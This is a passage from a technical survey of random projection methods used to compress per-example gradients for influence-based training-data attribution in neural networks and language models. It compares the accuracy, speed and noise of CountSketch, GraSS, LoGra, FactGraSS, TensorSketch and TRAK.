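This rare large error is why CountSketch lacks the general guarantee of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Woodruff cites a lower bound showing that any transform that works for arbitrary sets of $n$ points needs a number of non-zeros per column that grows with $\log n$ and, roughly, with $1/\varepsilon$. Very sparse matrices avoid this bound by preserving a more restricted set of points. In a gradient store, a single collision between two parameters with large gradients distorts scores throughout the store. Raising $s$ above 1 splits each coordinate over several buckets, so one collision causes less error, but the projection takes $s$ times as much computation.

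### Masks

A random mask keeps $k$ randomly chosen coordinates without transforming the gradient first, so the compression reads only $k$ numbers. Multiplying the inner product of the kept entries by $p/k$ gives an unbiased estimate of the full inner product. The noise in this estimate depends on whether many coordinates or only a few contribute to the inner product.

A random mask can miss a signal that is confined to a few parameters. In Nautiyal's experiment, if the signal from the trigger word sat in a single row of the embedding table, about 1,500 of the model's 1.5 billion parameters, a random mask of 65,536 coordinates would have only about a 6% chance of including any of it.

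Hu and colleagues also tried learning which coordinates to keep. Their selective mask gives every coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent. The objective is the average correlation between inner products of the full gradients and those of the weighted gradients, minus a penalty on the total weight that pushes most weights towards zero. The mask then keeps the coordinates with the largest weights. Fitting it requires uncompressed gradients for a set of training examples and queries, and the result is tuned to queries like those, whereas a random projection does not depend on the queries.

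Hu and colleagues found that the learned mask was only slightly better than a random one, and sometimes worse. On GPT-2, they applied random masks separately to the inputs and outputs of each linear layer. Keeping 4,096 numbers per layer gave an LDS of 0.239, compared with 0.234 for Gaussian projections of the same size. At 256 numbers per layer, the random masks scored 0.103 and the Gaussian projections 0.119. Hu and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of why random masks work to future research.

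### GraSS

GraSS combines the two ideas by first masking the gradient down to $k'$ coordinates, with $k'$ several times larger than $k$, and then applying a CountSketch to reduce those to $k$. The amount of computation is proportional to $k'$, not to the number of parameters. The sketch allows GraSS to sample many more coordinates than there is room to store.

Hu and colleagues base this design on the sparsity of per-example gradients. A ReLU, a common activation function in older networks, outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If a unit outputs zero on an example, changing its incoming weights slightly has no effect on the loss, so the gradients of those weights are zero. Different units are inactive on different examples, so averaging gradients over a batch removes this sparsity.

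The GraSS paper argues that many other activation functions behave similarly, but this argument is weaker for current language models. These mostly use smooth activation functions, whose outputs are rarely exactly zero. The gradient for a text is also a sum over hundreds of tokens, which leaves fewer zeros, just as summing over a batch does. However, GraSS does not need exact zeros to be fast, because its mask discards most coordinates anyway.

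Hu and colleagues evaluated the methods within TRAK, which also inverts a projected curvature matrix. The table gives the LDS for two of their models, with the compression time in seconds in brackets. ResNet9 is an image classifier with 4.8 million parameters, and Music Transformer is a piano music generator with 13.3 million.

| Model and method | $k = 2{,}048$ | $k = 4{,}096$ | $k = 8{,}192$ |
|---|---|---|---|
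| ResNet9: random mask | 0.369 (0.10) | 0.412 (0.11) | 0.424 (0.13) |
| ResNet9: selective mask | 0.371 (0.10) | 0.402 (0.09) | 0.429 (0.11) |
| ResNet9: CountSketch | 0.413 (12.4) | 0.450 (12.2) | 0.475 (17.5) |
| ResNet9: GraSS, random mask | 0.412 (0.37) | 0.436 (0.36) | 0.455 (0.40) |
| ResNet9: TRAK's projection | 0.416 (31.5) | 0.450 (48.2) | 0.475 (81.9) |
| Music Transformer: random mask | 0.128 (0.53) | 0.146 (0.51) | 0.147 (0.52) |
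| Music Transformer: selective mask | 0.143 (0.38) | 0.160 (0.40) | 0.159 (0.43) |
| Music Transformer: CountSketch | 0.306 (21.6) | 0.353 (21.2) | 0.386 (21.3) |
| Music Transformer: GraSS, random mask | 0.284 (2.7) | 0.324 (2.6) | 0.341 (2.7) |
| Music Transformer: TRAK's projection | 0.291 (100.8) | 0.359 (156.1) | 0.401 (269.9) |

On ResNet9 at $k = 2{,}048$, GraSS is about 90 times faster than TRAK's projection, and its LDS is within 0.004. At $k = 8{,}192$ it is about 200 times faster, and its LDS is 0.02 lower. The initial mask reduces the LDS more on Music Transformer, by 0.06 at $k = 8{,}192$, even though GraSS kept about 524,000 coordinates there, compared with 33,000 for ResNet9. Using a selective mask inside GraSS changed the LDS by less than 0.01 in every case.

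GraSS saves time but needs more storage to match plain CountSketch. On ResNet9 it needs $k = 8{,}192$ to do slightly better than plain CountSketch does at $k = 4{,}096$, and on Music Transformer even $k = 8{,}192$ is not enough. Plain CountSketch may be the better choice when storage is the tighter constraint.

Hu and colleagues retrained on 50 subsets, fewer than a stable LDS usually requires, so a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence that one method is better than another. For each method, model and dataset, they chose the damping that gave the best LDS on a tenth of the test examples. This treats the methods evenly, but it means the reported scores are close to the best each method can achieve. The times include compression but not gradient computation.

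The baseline may also be mislabelled. Hu and colleagues call TRAK's projection a fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform, whereas Schioppa describes the same software as generating a dense matrix in chunks. The timings fit Schioppa's description better. A Hadamard transform would take almost the same time at all three values of $k$, but the baseline's time rises by a nearly constant amount with each extra 2,048 dimensions on both models. The large speed-ups are therefore probably relative to dense projection, and could be much smaller relative to a well-implemented Hadamard transform.

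### Data movement on GPUs and TPUs

Any of the constructions that require fewer operations would be adequate if arithmetic were the only consideration. The figures below are for one 512-token example, with 8 billion parameters and $k = 8{,}192$.

| Projection | Operations | Relative to the forward and backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Dense matrix | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 530% |
| Hadamard transform | $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ | 1% |
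| CountSketch | $8 \times 10^{9}$ | 0.03% |
| GraSS with $k' = 32{,}768$ | $3 \times 10^{4}$ | negligible |

In practice, GPUs spend much of their time moving data. A CountSketch program typically divides the gradient among thousands of threads, each of which adds its entries to random places in the output. When two threads try to update the same place, one has to wait. These delays are worst when $k$ is small, because more threads then compete for each place. Hu and colleagues wrote GPU code to reduce the waiting. On vectors of 131,072 entries, it was faster than dense multiplication from about $k = 256$ upwards, but several times slower at $k = 64$. This slowness at small $k$ is a problem for methods that project each side of a layer to a few dozen numbers. FactGraSS, a version of GraSS for linear layers, is designed to avoid it.

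Dwaraknath, Kim and Pilanci (2026), in *FLASHSKETCH*, changed the matrix to suit the hardware. They divide the gradient and the output into the same number of blocks and connect each output block to a small number $\kappa$ of input blocks, chosen by random permutations. Within each connected pair, they hash coordinates to random outputs as in an ordinary sparse transform. One group of threads can then handle a whole output block. It reads the connected input blocks, accumulates the sums in its own fast memory, and writes the result to the GPU's main memory once. The code also generates the hashes as it runs, whereas the GraSS code needs them as an input. Storing them for an unmasked gradient of 8 billion entries would take 32 GB at four bytes each.

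Block sparsity makes the mixing less thorough. With $\kappa = 1$, each input block reaches only one output block, so a gradient concentrated in a single input block would affect only a small part of the $k$ outputs. Increasing $\kappa$ spreads the gradient over more outputs but makes the program read each input block more often. Dwaraknath and colleagues prove that the required $k$ depends on how unevenly the vectors are distributed over connected groups of blocks, and that random permutations reduce this unevenness as $\kappa$ grows. They chose $\kappa$ by experiment.

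Dwaraknath and colleagues benchmarked FlashSketch on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. Averaged over inputs and settings, it estimated inner products 4.2 times as fast as the GraSS code, 7.6 times as fast as dense Gaussian projection and 16 times as fast as a subsampled Hadamard transform. The Hadamard transform was therefore slower than the dense projection it is supposed to improve on, at least for matrices small enough to fit on one GPU. When they put FlashSketch into the GraSS pipeline for a small network trained on handwritten digits, the sketching step ran up to about 3.2 times faster with no loss in LDS. They expect the largest gains when the input is dense and $k$ is far below $p$ but still large enough to keep the whole GPU busy.

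Schioppa found an even larger hardware effect on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. The fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss transform took 123 milliseconds per GPT-2 gradient on a V100 and 9 seconds on a TPU. It is slow on the TPU because its last step looks up entries at random positions in memory. Schioppa's replacements avoid these lookups by writing the large Hadamard matrix as a Kronecker product of small ones. Shuffling the rows of the small factors scrambles the outputs with little computation, so the program can keep the first $k$ outputs.

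Schioppa tested three designs. AFJL applies random signs and the shuffled Hadamard matrix, then multiplies each output by a random Gaussian number. AFFD does the same, then applies a second shuffled Hadamard matrix. QK replaces the Hadamard matrix with a product of small random rotations. The last two columns give the smallest $k$, among powers of two, at which the estimated inner products of GPT-2 gradients reached a given correlation with the exact ones.

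| Sketch | V100 (ms) | TPU v2 (ms) | $k$ for correlation 0.95 | $k$ for correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Johnson–Lindenstrauss | 123 | 8,997 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| AFJL | 116 | 89 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| AFFD | 205 | 134 | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| QK | 82 | 64 | 16,384 | 131,072 |

QK is the fastest and uses the least memory while it runs, but it must store 16 times as many numbers as AFFD to reach the same accuracy. Schioppa's theoretical bounds are also better for AFFD. For a store that will serve many queries, saving a tenth of a second per gradient is unlikely to justify 16 times the disk space. On a GPU, replacing the Hadamard matrix with a fast Fourier transform cuts AFFD's time to 104 milliseconds, which removes most of the speed difference.

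One can also compute the projection without explicitly forming the gradient $g$. One adds $P^{\top}\omega$ to the parameters, where $\omega$ is a vector of $k$ zeros, and differentiates the loss with respect to $\omega$. By the chain rule, the result is $Pg$. In Schioppa's tests, this was slower than projecting an explicit gradient for every sketch, by factors between 1.1 and 2.5. Schioppa suspects that this is because it accesses memory more often.

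### Using only some layers

Before these faster projections were available, researchers often computed gradients for only one layer to make the problem smaller. Garima and colleagues used the last layer, but a later paper by Yeh and colleagues recommended the token embeddings for language tasks.

Schioppa tested single-layer gradients as a substitute for the full gradient, using 4,096 pairs of examples and GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. Across the pairs, the correlation between the inner product of the full gradients and that of a single layer's gradients was 0.16 for the token embeddings, between 0.75 and 0.90 for the first five layers tested, and 0.38 for the sixth. The best single layer of BART, another language model, reached 0.91. An AFJL sketch of the full GPT-2 gradient reached 0.98 with only 8,192 numbers. Single layers also approximated the full model's curvature poorly. For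 nearly every layer, the ten largest eigenvalues differed from the full model's by about 20% or more on average, even after the best linear rescaling.

The correlations measure agreement with the full inner product, so they do not show which layer best predicts the effect of retraining. A single layer can also be enough for a particular task. Garima and colleagues, for example, found mislabeled images using only the last layer. But increasing $k$ does not reduce the error from leaving out layers, and drawing a new random matrix does not reveal it.

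Many current methods still leave out some parameters. Heo and colleagues, for example, use the attention and feed-forward layers and exclude the embeddings, output head and normalisation parameters. The low correlation for GPT-2's embeddings suggests that they contribute little to most inner products, so excluding them probably does little harm on average. This is riskier for queries about rare words, since much of what the model learns about a rare word may be in that word's row of the embedding table.

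## Projecting each layer's gradient from both sides

Linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix, hold most of a large language model's parameters. A linear layer's gradient is a sum over tokens, and each term is the outer product of two vectors. A program can compress the two vectors before multiplying them, so it never has to form the full gradient, as it would to project with a dense matrix or a CountSketch. This makes random projection efficient enough to run inside the backward pass of a model with billions of parameters, but it adds noise for some pairs of gradients.

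### Outer products of errors and activations

Take a linear layer with weight matrix $W$. For token $t$ it receives an input activation $a_t$ and produces the output $Wa_t$. Let $e_t$ be the error vector, the gradient of the loss with respect to that output. The weight $W_{ij}$ multiplies the $j$-th input and adds the result to the $i$-th output, so raising it slightly changes the loss at a rate of $e_{t,i}\,a_{t,j}$. Every token passes through the same weights, and the effects add up. The layer's gradient, written as a matrix of the same shape as $W$, is therefore

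$$G = \sum_t e_t a_t^{\top}.$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix that contains every entry of one vector multiplied by every entry of the other. Training computes both vectors anyway, $a_t$ in the forward pass and $e_t$ in the backward pass.

Two-sided projection uses one small random matrix for each side, $P_{\text{out}}$ for the errors and $P_{\text{in}}$ for the activations. Multiplying $G$ by both gives

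$$P_{\text{out}}\, G\, P_{\text{in}}^{\top} = \sum_t (P_{\text{out}} e_t)(P_{\text{in}} a_t)^{\top}.$$

The left side starts from the full gradient. The right side needs only the short vectors $P_{\text{out}}e_t$ and $P_{\text{in}}a_t$.

Suppose one token has error (2, −1) and activation (3, 1, 0). The gradient has rows (6, 2, 0) and (−3, −1, 0). Projecting the error with the signs (+, +) gives 1, and projecting the activation with (+, −, +) gives 2, so their product is 2. Applying the matching products of signs to the six entries of the gradient gives 6 − 2 − 3 + 1, which is also 2.

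Two-sided projection is thus an ordinary random projection with an unusual matrix. If $\text{vec}(G)$ stacks the columns of $G$ into one long vector, then

$$\text{vec}(P_{\text{out}}\, G\, P_{\text{in}}^{\top}) = (P_{\text{in}} \otimes P_{\text{out}})\,\text{vec}(G).$$

The Kronecker product $P_{\text{in}} \otimes P_{\text{out}}$ has one row for every pairing of a row of $P_{\text{in}}$ with a row of $P_{\text{out}}$. In that row, the entry for $W_{ij}$ is the $i$-th entry of the $P_{\text{out}}$ row times the $j$-th entry of the $P_{\text{in}}$ row. The two small matrices are independent, so the inner product of two projected gradients still equals, on average, the inner product of the original gradients.

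Projecting the gradient of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs to 64 dimensions on each side gives large savings over a dense projection that keeps the same number of values. The comparison below is for a text of 512 tokens.

| | Dense projection | Two-sided projection |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the layer's gradient | 16.8 million | 16.8 million |
| Numbers stored per example | 4,096 | 4,096 |
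| Random entries in the projection | $6.9 \times 10^{10}$ | 524,288 |
| Multiplications per example | $7.7 \times 10^{10}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{8}$ |

Forming the full gradient $G$ for one text takes $8.6 \times 10^9$ multiplications, 32 times as many as the whole two-sided calculation. A method that needs $G$ would therefore take more computation even if the projection itself took none.

### The noise from a shared factor

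The 4,096 rows of the Kronecker product come from only 128 independent random rows, which makes the estimates much noisier for some pairs of gradients. The size of the effect can be calculated by applying the variance formula for dense Gaussian projection to each side separately. The papers that introduced the method do not include this calculation.

Consider two gradients with one token each. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine between their error vectors and $\beta$ the cosine between their activations. The true cosine between the gradients is $\alpha\beta$. Two-sided projection estimates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ independently, from $\sqrt{k}$ dimensions each, and multiplies the estimates. With gradients scaled to unit length before projection, the two estimates have variances $(1+\alpha^2)/\sqrt{k}$ and $(1+\beta^2)/\sqrt{k}$, and the variance of their product is

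$$\frac{(1+\alpha^2)(1+\beta^2)}{k} + \frac{\alpha^2(1+\beta^2) + \beta^2(1+\alpha^2)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

The second term shrinks only with the square root of $k$, and a dense projection has no comparable term. This term is zero when both cosines are zero, and large when the gradients share one factor and differ in the other. In the table, the activations are always orthogonal, so the true cosine between the gradients is zero in every row, and a dense projection with $k = 4{,}096$ would have noise of 0.016.

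| Cosine between the error vectors | Noise with 64 dimensions a side | Dense $k$ with the same noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 | 4,096 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | about 2,480 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | about 240 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 62 |

In the last row the error vectors are identical, so the score depends entirely on how well 64 dimensions preserve the orthogonality of the activations. The other 64 dimensions are used to estimate a cosine that is already 1. The layer's 4,096 stored numbers therefore give an estimate no more accurate than 62 numbers from a dense projection would.

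Shared factors occur in language models. In models such as Llama, which add position information only inside the attention step, the first attention layer receives the same input vector for a given token in every text. Two texts that use the same token in unrelated ways can therefore produce gradient terms with identical activations and very different errors.

The noise in a real score is usually lower than in this worst case. A text's gradient sums hundreds of outer products that point in different directions, and two such sums rarely share a whole factor. Each layer also has its own random matrices, so the errors partly cancel across layers. If 224 layers contributed equally to a cosine and each had noise of 0.127, the noise on the total would be below 0.01. However, Choe and colleagues report that a few tokens with very large gradients can dominate the gradient of a whole sequence. Such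 a gradient is close to a single outer product, so the noise can approach the worst case.

### From TracIn's appendix to LoGra

Garima and colleagues describe two-sided projection in the last technical appendix of their TracIn paper. They start from the fact that, when a layer processes one vector per example, the inner product of two gradients exactly equals the inner product of the error vectors times the inner product of the activations, so it can be computed without forming either gradient. Storing each example's error and activation vectors separately would also save space, but they point out that fast nearest-neighbour search needs one vector per example. They get one by projecting both sides of the gradient and flattening the result.

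They used the outer-product structure on the final layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, for 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, keeping 1,472 numbers per gradient. That layer has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, so its two vectors take only 3,048 numbers without projection. Projection helps much more with text, because a 512-token text has 512 pairs of vectors, or 4.2 million numbers for the layer in the first table. The exact shortcut also has to compare every token of one text with every token of the other.

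In 2023, Choenni and colleagues applied the method to a language model in their multilingual study. They used 256 dimensions, or 16 on each side. By the formula above, the noise on one layer's cosine can then reach 0.27 when two gradients share a factor, compared with 0.06 for a dense projection.

LoGra (low-rank gradient projection) uses the same projection as TracIn's appendix, though Choe and colleagues describe their version as a new algorithm. LoGra adds a simple way to compute the projection during backpropagation, a curvature matrix for each layer in the projected space, and an alternative to random matrices.

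The implementation places a small bypass beside each linear layer. The bypass multiplies the activation by $P_{\text{in}}$, then by a small square matrix $B$, then by $P_{\text{out}}^{\top}$, and adds the result to the layer's output:

$$\text{output}_t = W a_t + P_{\text{out}}^{\top} B P_{\text{in}}\, a_t.$$

$B$ contains only zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before. $B$ is a linear layer with input $P_{\text{in}}a_t$ and error vector $P_{\text{out}}e_t$, and its gradient is the sum of their outer products, which is the projected gradient of $W$. Standard software for per-example gradients can compute it without special code. Apart from $B$, the bypass has the same shape as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains two thin matrices beside each frozen weight matrix.

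Differentiating with respect to added zeros, as LoGra does, made Schioppa's sketches slower, but LoGra's bypass never produces a vector as long as the model's parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters and $k$ of about 4,000, Choe and colleagues put the projection matrices at about 1 GB, compared with 128 TB for a dense projection.

LoGra estimates each layer's curvature by averaging the outer products of its projected gradients. Within the projected space, this needs no further factorisation of the kind EK-FAC makes, and Choe and colleagues consider that one reason for LoGra's accuracy. But the size of the curvature matrix limits how many dimensions a layer's projection can have. Doubling the dimensions on each side quadruples the storage needed for projected gradients and makes the curvature matrix 16 times as large. Hu and colleagues calculate that at 256 dimensions a side, a single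 layer's curvature matrix has 4.3 billion entries. Reducing the noise from shared factors by adding dimensions therefore requires much more storage and memory.

### Random and PCA initialisation

The rows of $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ can be random, or they can be the principal directions of the layer's activations and errors. Choe and colleagues tried both, and call the second option PCA initialisation. In K-FAC's approximation, each principal direction of a layer's curvature pairs one eigenvector from the activation side with one from the error side, so keeping the top 64 eigenvectors on each side roughly preserves the directions of highest curvature. Damping gives the remaining directions little weight, so in theory dropping them should have little effect.

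The selection is approximate because it keeps a 64 × 64 block of pairings. It excludes the pairing of the strongest error direction with the 65th activation direction, even if that pairing has far higher curvature than the weakest one in the block.

PCA initialisation was more accurate than random initialisation on two image classifiers, a simple fully connected network and a convolutional network, but it did relatively poorly on GPT-2. Choe and colleagues suspect the cause is their K-FAC code, because they wrote it for networks that use each weight once per example, and a transformer applies the same weights to every token. They used random matrices for all their larger language models.

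### LoGra's accuracy and speed

Choe and colleagues measured accuracy on the same three models, which are small enough to retrain up to 1,800 times. They projected each side of the gradient to 128 dimensions. In the first test, they removed the training examples that a method ranked highest for a query, retrained the model and checked how much its output for the query changed. For the image classifiers, they counted how many of 100 correctly classified test images became misclassified. For GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, they measured how much worse the model predicted 50 test passages. The second test was LDS, computed from 100 random halves of the training data, with 5 to 20 models retrained on each half.

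LoGra scored slightly below EK-FAC influence in these tests and clearly above plain gradient inner products and representation similarity. It also beat TRAK on the image classifiers. Choe and colleagues did not run TRAK on GPT-2, because TRAK had no public implementation for language modelling.

The large-scale runs used 64 dimensions a side to save disk space, a setting the published accuracy tests do not cover. Some evidence comes from the GraSS experiments of Hu and colleagues on GPT-2, where LoGra's LDS was still rising steeply between 32 and 64 dimensions a side. This suggests that 64 a side loses some accuracy.

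For models with billions of parameters, TRAK and Arnoldi IF, an earlier method that also projects onto a low-dimensional space, both ran out of memory on an 80 GB A100, so EK-FAC was the only baseline. The table shows the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct in half precision on one A100.

| Stage and setting | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, one text at a time | 1,740 tokens/s, then 419 tokens/s in a second phase; 71 to 80 GB | 3,430 tokens/s; 23 GB |
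| Preparation, 16 texts at a time | not reported | 4,696 tokens/s; 79 GB |
| Scoring, 4 queries at a time | 12.2 pairs/s; 75 GB | 1,600 pairs/s; 14 GB |
| Scoring, 256 queries at a time | not reported | 79,000 pairs/s; 15 GB |
| Disk space | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |

Choe and colleagues' abstract reports a 6,500-fold gain in throughput and a fivefold cut in GPU memory, both for the scoring stage. With both methods handling four queries at a time, LoGra was 131 times as fast as EK-FAC because it read from its store. Raising the number of queries to 256 accounted for the remaining factor of about 50. Neither part of the throughput gain measures how fast the projection itself is. During preparation, LoGra used far less memory than EK-FAC when processing one text at a time, but as much with the larger batches that made LoGra fastest.

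Choe and colleagues could not retrain the large models, so they looked at the highest-scoring texts from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For Llama3's answer about a product for manipulating dreams, the top result was a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. Results for Pythia-1.4B were much worse. When that model ended an answer about American healthcare with a garbled web address, the top results included code fragments full of image links. Choe and colleagues suspect that the address dominated the query's gradient. They also had to divide each score by a measure of the text's influence on itself to keep training texts with large gradients from filling the top of the list. A similar topic is weak evidence that a text affected the model, and these examples cannot show how much the projection contributed to the failures.

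*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of projection with EK-FAC to choose instruction-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B.

### FactGraSS

LoGra's projection step still multiplies by two dense matrices for every token. Replacing each matrix with a CountSketch slows the program, because the outputs are too small for CountSketch to run well on a GPU. To avoid such small outputs, FactGraSS first keeps a random subset of the entries of each activation and error vector, typically twice as many as LoGra has dimensions on each side. It then multiplies the shortened vectors to form a small block of the gradient and applies one CountSketch to the whole block.

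For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, FactGraSS keeps 128 entries on each side, forms a block of 16,384 gradient entries, and compresses the block to 4,096 values. This takes about 16,000 multiplications per token, compared with 528,000 for LoGra. According to Hu and colleagues' analysis, FactGraSS could keep up to about 512 entries on each side and still need less arithmetic than LoGra.

The results below are for GPT-2, with compression time in seconds in brackets.

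| Numbers kept per layer | LoGra | CountSketch on each side | FactGraSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.119 (20.5) | 0.124 (132.5) | 0.113 (6.6) |
| 1,024 | 0.182 (21.0) | 0.190 (133.4) | 0.178 (7.4) |
| 4,096 | 0.234 (22.2) | 0.239 (136.5) | 0.236 (6.3) |

FactGraSS was about three times as fast as LoGra, and the differences in LDS are too small to show which method is better by that measure with only 50 retraining subsets. But FactGraSS's block contains about a thousandth of the layer's weights, so, like any random mask, it can miss a signal confined to a few weights.

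Hu and colleagues claim up to 165% higher throughput than LoGra on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but this figure covers only the compression step, after the forward and backward passes have produced the activations and errors. They measured gains of 165% to 175% for that step, from about 27,000 to 73,000 tokens per second. Throughput for the whole process of building the store rose by 15% to 18%. With 4,096 numbers per layer, processing a billion tokens would take about 32 hours on their H200 GPU instead of 38. Compression already took up a small part of the total time with LoGra, so even an instant projection could not have saved much more.

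### TensorSketch

Two-sided projection arranges its $k$ numbers in a $\sqrt{k} \times \sqrt{k}$ grid, so each factor gets only $\sqrt{k}$ dimensions. TensorSketch instead compresses the error vector and the activation with separate CountSketches of $k$ buckets each, then combines the results by circular convolution. If entry $i$ of the error vector falls in bucket 5 and entry $j$ of the activation in bucket 9, their product goes into bucket 14, and bucket numbers wrap around to the start when the sum exceeds $k$. The result is a CountSketch of the full outer product, and a fast Fourier transform computes the convolution in about $k \log k$ operations per token.

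This mostly removes the penalty for shared factors. When two gradients have identical error vectors and orthogonal activations, and all the vectors are spread over many coordinates, a similar calculation gives a variance of about $2/k$. At $k = 4{,}096$ the noise is 0.022, compared with 0.127 for two-sided projection.

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) uses TensorSketch on models that apply the same block of layers several times before producing an output. An ordinary TracIn score adds up a training example's effect over all the repetitions. The method splits the query's gradient into one part per repetition and takes the inner product of each part with the training gradient, which shows at which repetitions the example matters. These inner products sum exactly to the TracIn score, so a score near zero can be the sum of a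 large positive effect at an early repetition and a large negative one later.

Full gradients would make this impractical, because every example needs one for each repetition. In a 135-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the repeated block has about 100 million parameters in 48 arrays. Kaissis and colleagues keep 2,048 numbers for each array, which cuts memory about a thousandfold. They prove that the estimates are correct on average and that their variance shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, without the $1/\sqrt{k}$ term in two-sided projection, which shrinks more slowly.

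### Recording gradients during training

In its published experiments, LoGra computes the training gradients in a separate pass after training, although training has already produced and discarded the same activations and errors. Traceprop (Nautiyal, 2026) projects these activations and errors during training, using sparse random matrices on both sides. It also accumulates two small K-FAC matrices per layer from the projected vectors, so neither the gradients nor the curvature needs an extra pass.

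Nautiyal timed Traceprop against LogIX, the software that Choe and colleagues released with LoGra. Both ran inside LoRA fine-tuning and projected each side of the gradient to only 8 dimensions. On Pythia-1B, Traceprop added 2.6% to the training time and LogIX with random matrices added 10.7%. LogIX with its default PCA initialisation added 148%, nearly all of it from the extra pass that finds the principal directions. On Pythia-6.9B, Traceprop added 11.3% and LogIX with random matrices added 27.0%. The two models ran at different numerical precision, so the rise in Traceprop's overhead from 2.6% to 11.3% does not show how it grows with model size.

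The accuracy comparison used a small transformer that Nautiyal could retrain many times. Traceprop reached an LDS of 0.641 and LogIX with random matrices reached 0.639, a difference well within the margin of error. PCA initialisation scored 0.629, and in a paired comparison it was reliably worse than random. This agrees with Choe and colleagues' result for GPT-2, so both tests on transformers favour random matrices over principal directions from K-FAC. However, much of the gap came from damping. PCA initialisation was 0.04 behind before Nautiyal tuned the damping separately for each layer, and 0.01 behind afterwards.

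Repeating the accuracy test on a fine-tuned Pythia-160M failed because no method's LDS rose above about 0.07 and the retrained models were too noisy to rank the methods. Nautiyal suggests that a pretrained model barely depends on any single fine-tuning example. The paper proves a distortion bound for dense projection but says only that the two-sided version is right on average. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* includes a theorem on such factored projections.

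When gradients are recorded during training, each one is also computed with the parameters the model had when it saw that example, whereas a store built afterwards uses the final parameters for every example. Nautiyal compared the two kinds of store in a single run and found similar accuracy, but did not test whether the difference was statistically significant.

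## Combining projection with curvature

The projections described so far approximate the inner product of two gradients. The influence score also depends on the curvature matrix $F$, which projection shrinks along with the gradients. However, correcting for curvature after projecting gives different scores from correcting before, and the methods used for language models differ in which step comes first.

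### Curvature from the stored gradients

Suppose $F$ is an average of outer products of per-example gradients. Then

$$PFP^{\top} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (Pg_i)(Pg_i)^{\top}.$$

The right-hand side contains only vectors that are already in the gradient store, so nobody has to form $F$ itself. Writing $\hat{F}$ for this $k \times k$ matrix, the score becomes

$$(Pg_{\text{query}})^{\top}\,(\hat{F} + \lambda I)^{-1}\,(Pg_{\text{train}}).$$

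Adding up the outer products for a million examples at $k = 8{,}192$ takes about $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations, about as many as computing the gradients of five 512-token texts with an 8-billion-parameter model. Inverting the resulting matrix takes around a hundredth as many operations as adding up the outer products.

The stored gradients are computed for the words that actually occur in the training texts, so $\hat{F}$ is a projection of the empirical Fisher matrix. Sindlinger and colleagues caution that the empirical Fisher matrix differs from the true one, which uses words sampled from the model's predictions, and that it only loosely approximates the curvature of the loss. Estimating the true Fisher matrix would take an extra backward pass per example.

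The two-parameter model from the first section shows why the order of the steps matters. Its curvature is 99 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, $\lambda$ is 1, and the query's gradient is (10, 1). Suppose the projection is a single row of random signs, which reduces each gradient to one number. The table gives the average score over the possible draws of the signs.

| Training example | Influence score | Project, then correct | Whiten, then project |
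|---|---|---|---|
| A, gradient (10, 0) | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| B, gradient (5, 4) | 2.5 | 0.53 | 2.5 |
| C, gradient (0, 10) | 5 | 0.10 | 5 |

After projection, $\hat{F}$ is the single number 100 for any choice of signs. Dividing every score by 101 doesn't change their order, so on average the examples keep the ranking of the plain inner products. Whitening the gradients before projecting them gives the right scores on average, because the inner product of two whitened gradients is their influence score. A single draw is still very noisy, with C scoring either 12.1 or −2.1.

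Projecting each gradient to a single number is an extreme case. With more dimensions, $\hat{F}$ can correct different directions by different amounts, and the number of dimensions needed depends on $\lambda$ and the eigenvalues of $F$. However, correcting after projection can still shift the average score, while whitening before projection adds only projection noise.

Whitening before projection requires a simplified curvature matrix such as K-FAC, because whitening with the exact $F$ is infeasible for a large model. Correcting for curvature after projection uses every correlation between the projected coordinates, but in a space that the projection has already distorted.

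### TRAK's algorithm

TRAK projects the per-example gradients first and then corrects for curvature. It treats the neural network as a logistic regression model, for which statisticians have had a good leave-one-out formula since 1981.

Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. TRAK works with the log-odds, $f = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, because the usual loss $-\log q$ equals $\log(1+e^{-f})$, which is the loss of a logistic regression with output $f$. It then assumes that $f$ changes linearly as the parameters move away from their trained values. Under that assumption, training the network amounts to fitting a logistic regression in which each example's features are the gradient $h$ of its log-odds.

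A regression with billions of features is still too large, so TRAK multiplies each gradient $h$ by a Gaussian projection matrix, which reduces it to $k$ numbers. It then sums the outer products of the projected gradients and inverts the resulting $k \times k$ matrix. The 1981 formula also weights the terms of this sum and divides by a quantity related to the example's leverage. Park and colleagues dropped the weights and the divisor after finding that they hardly affected the scores.

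Next, TRAK multiplies each training example's score by $1-q$. The loss gradient is $-(1-q)h$, so this factor restores the small influence of examples that the model already predicts well. An example with $q = 0.99$ gets a weight of 0.01.

Finally, TRAK repeats the calculation for $M$ models, each trained on a different random subset of the data and projected with a new matrix $P_m$, and averages:

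$$\text{score}_i = \left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} (P_m h_{\text{query}})^{\top}\Big(\sum_j (P_m h_j)(P_m h_j)^{\top}\Big)^{-1} P_m h_i\right]\cdot\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(1-q_i)\right].$$

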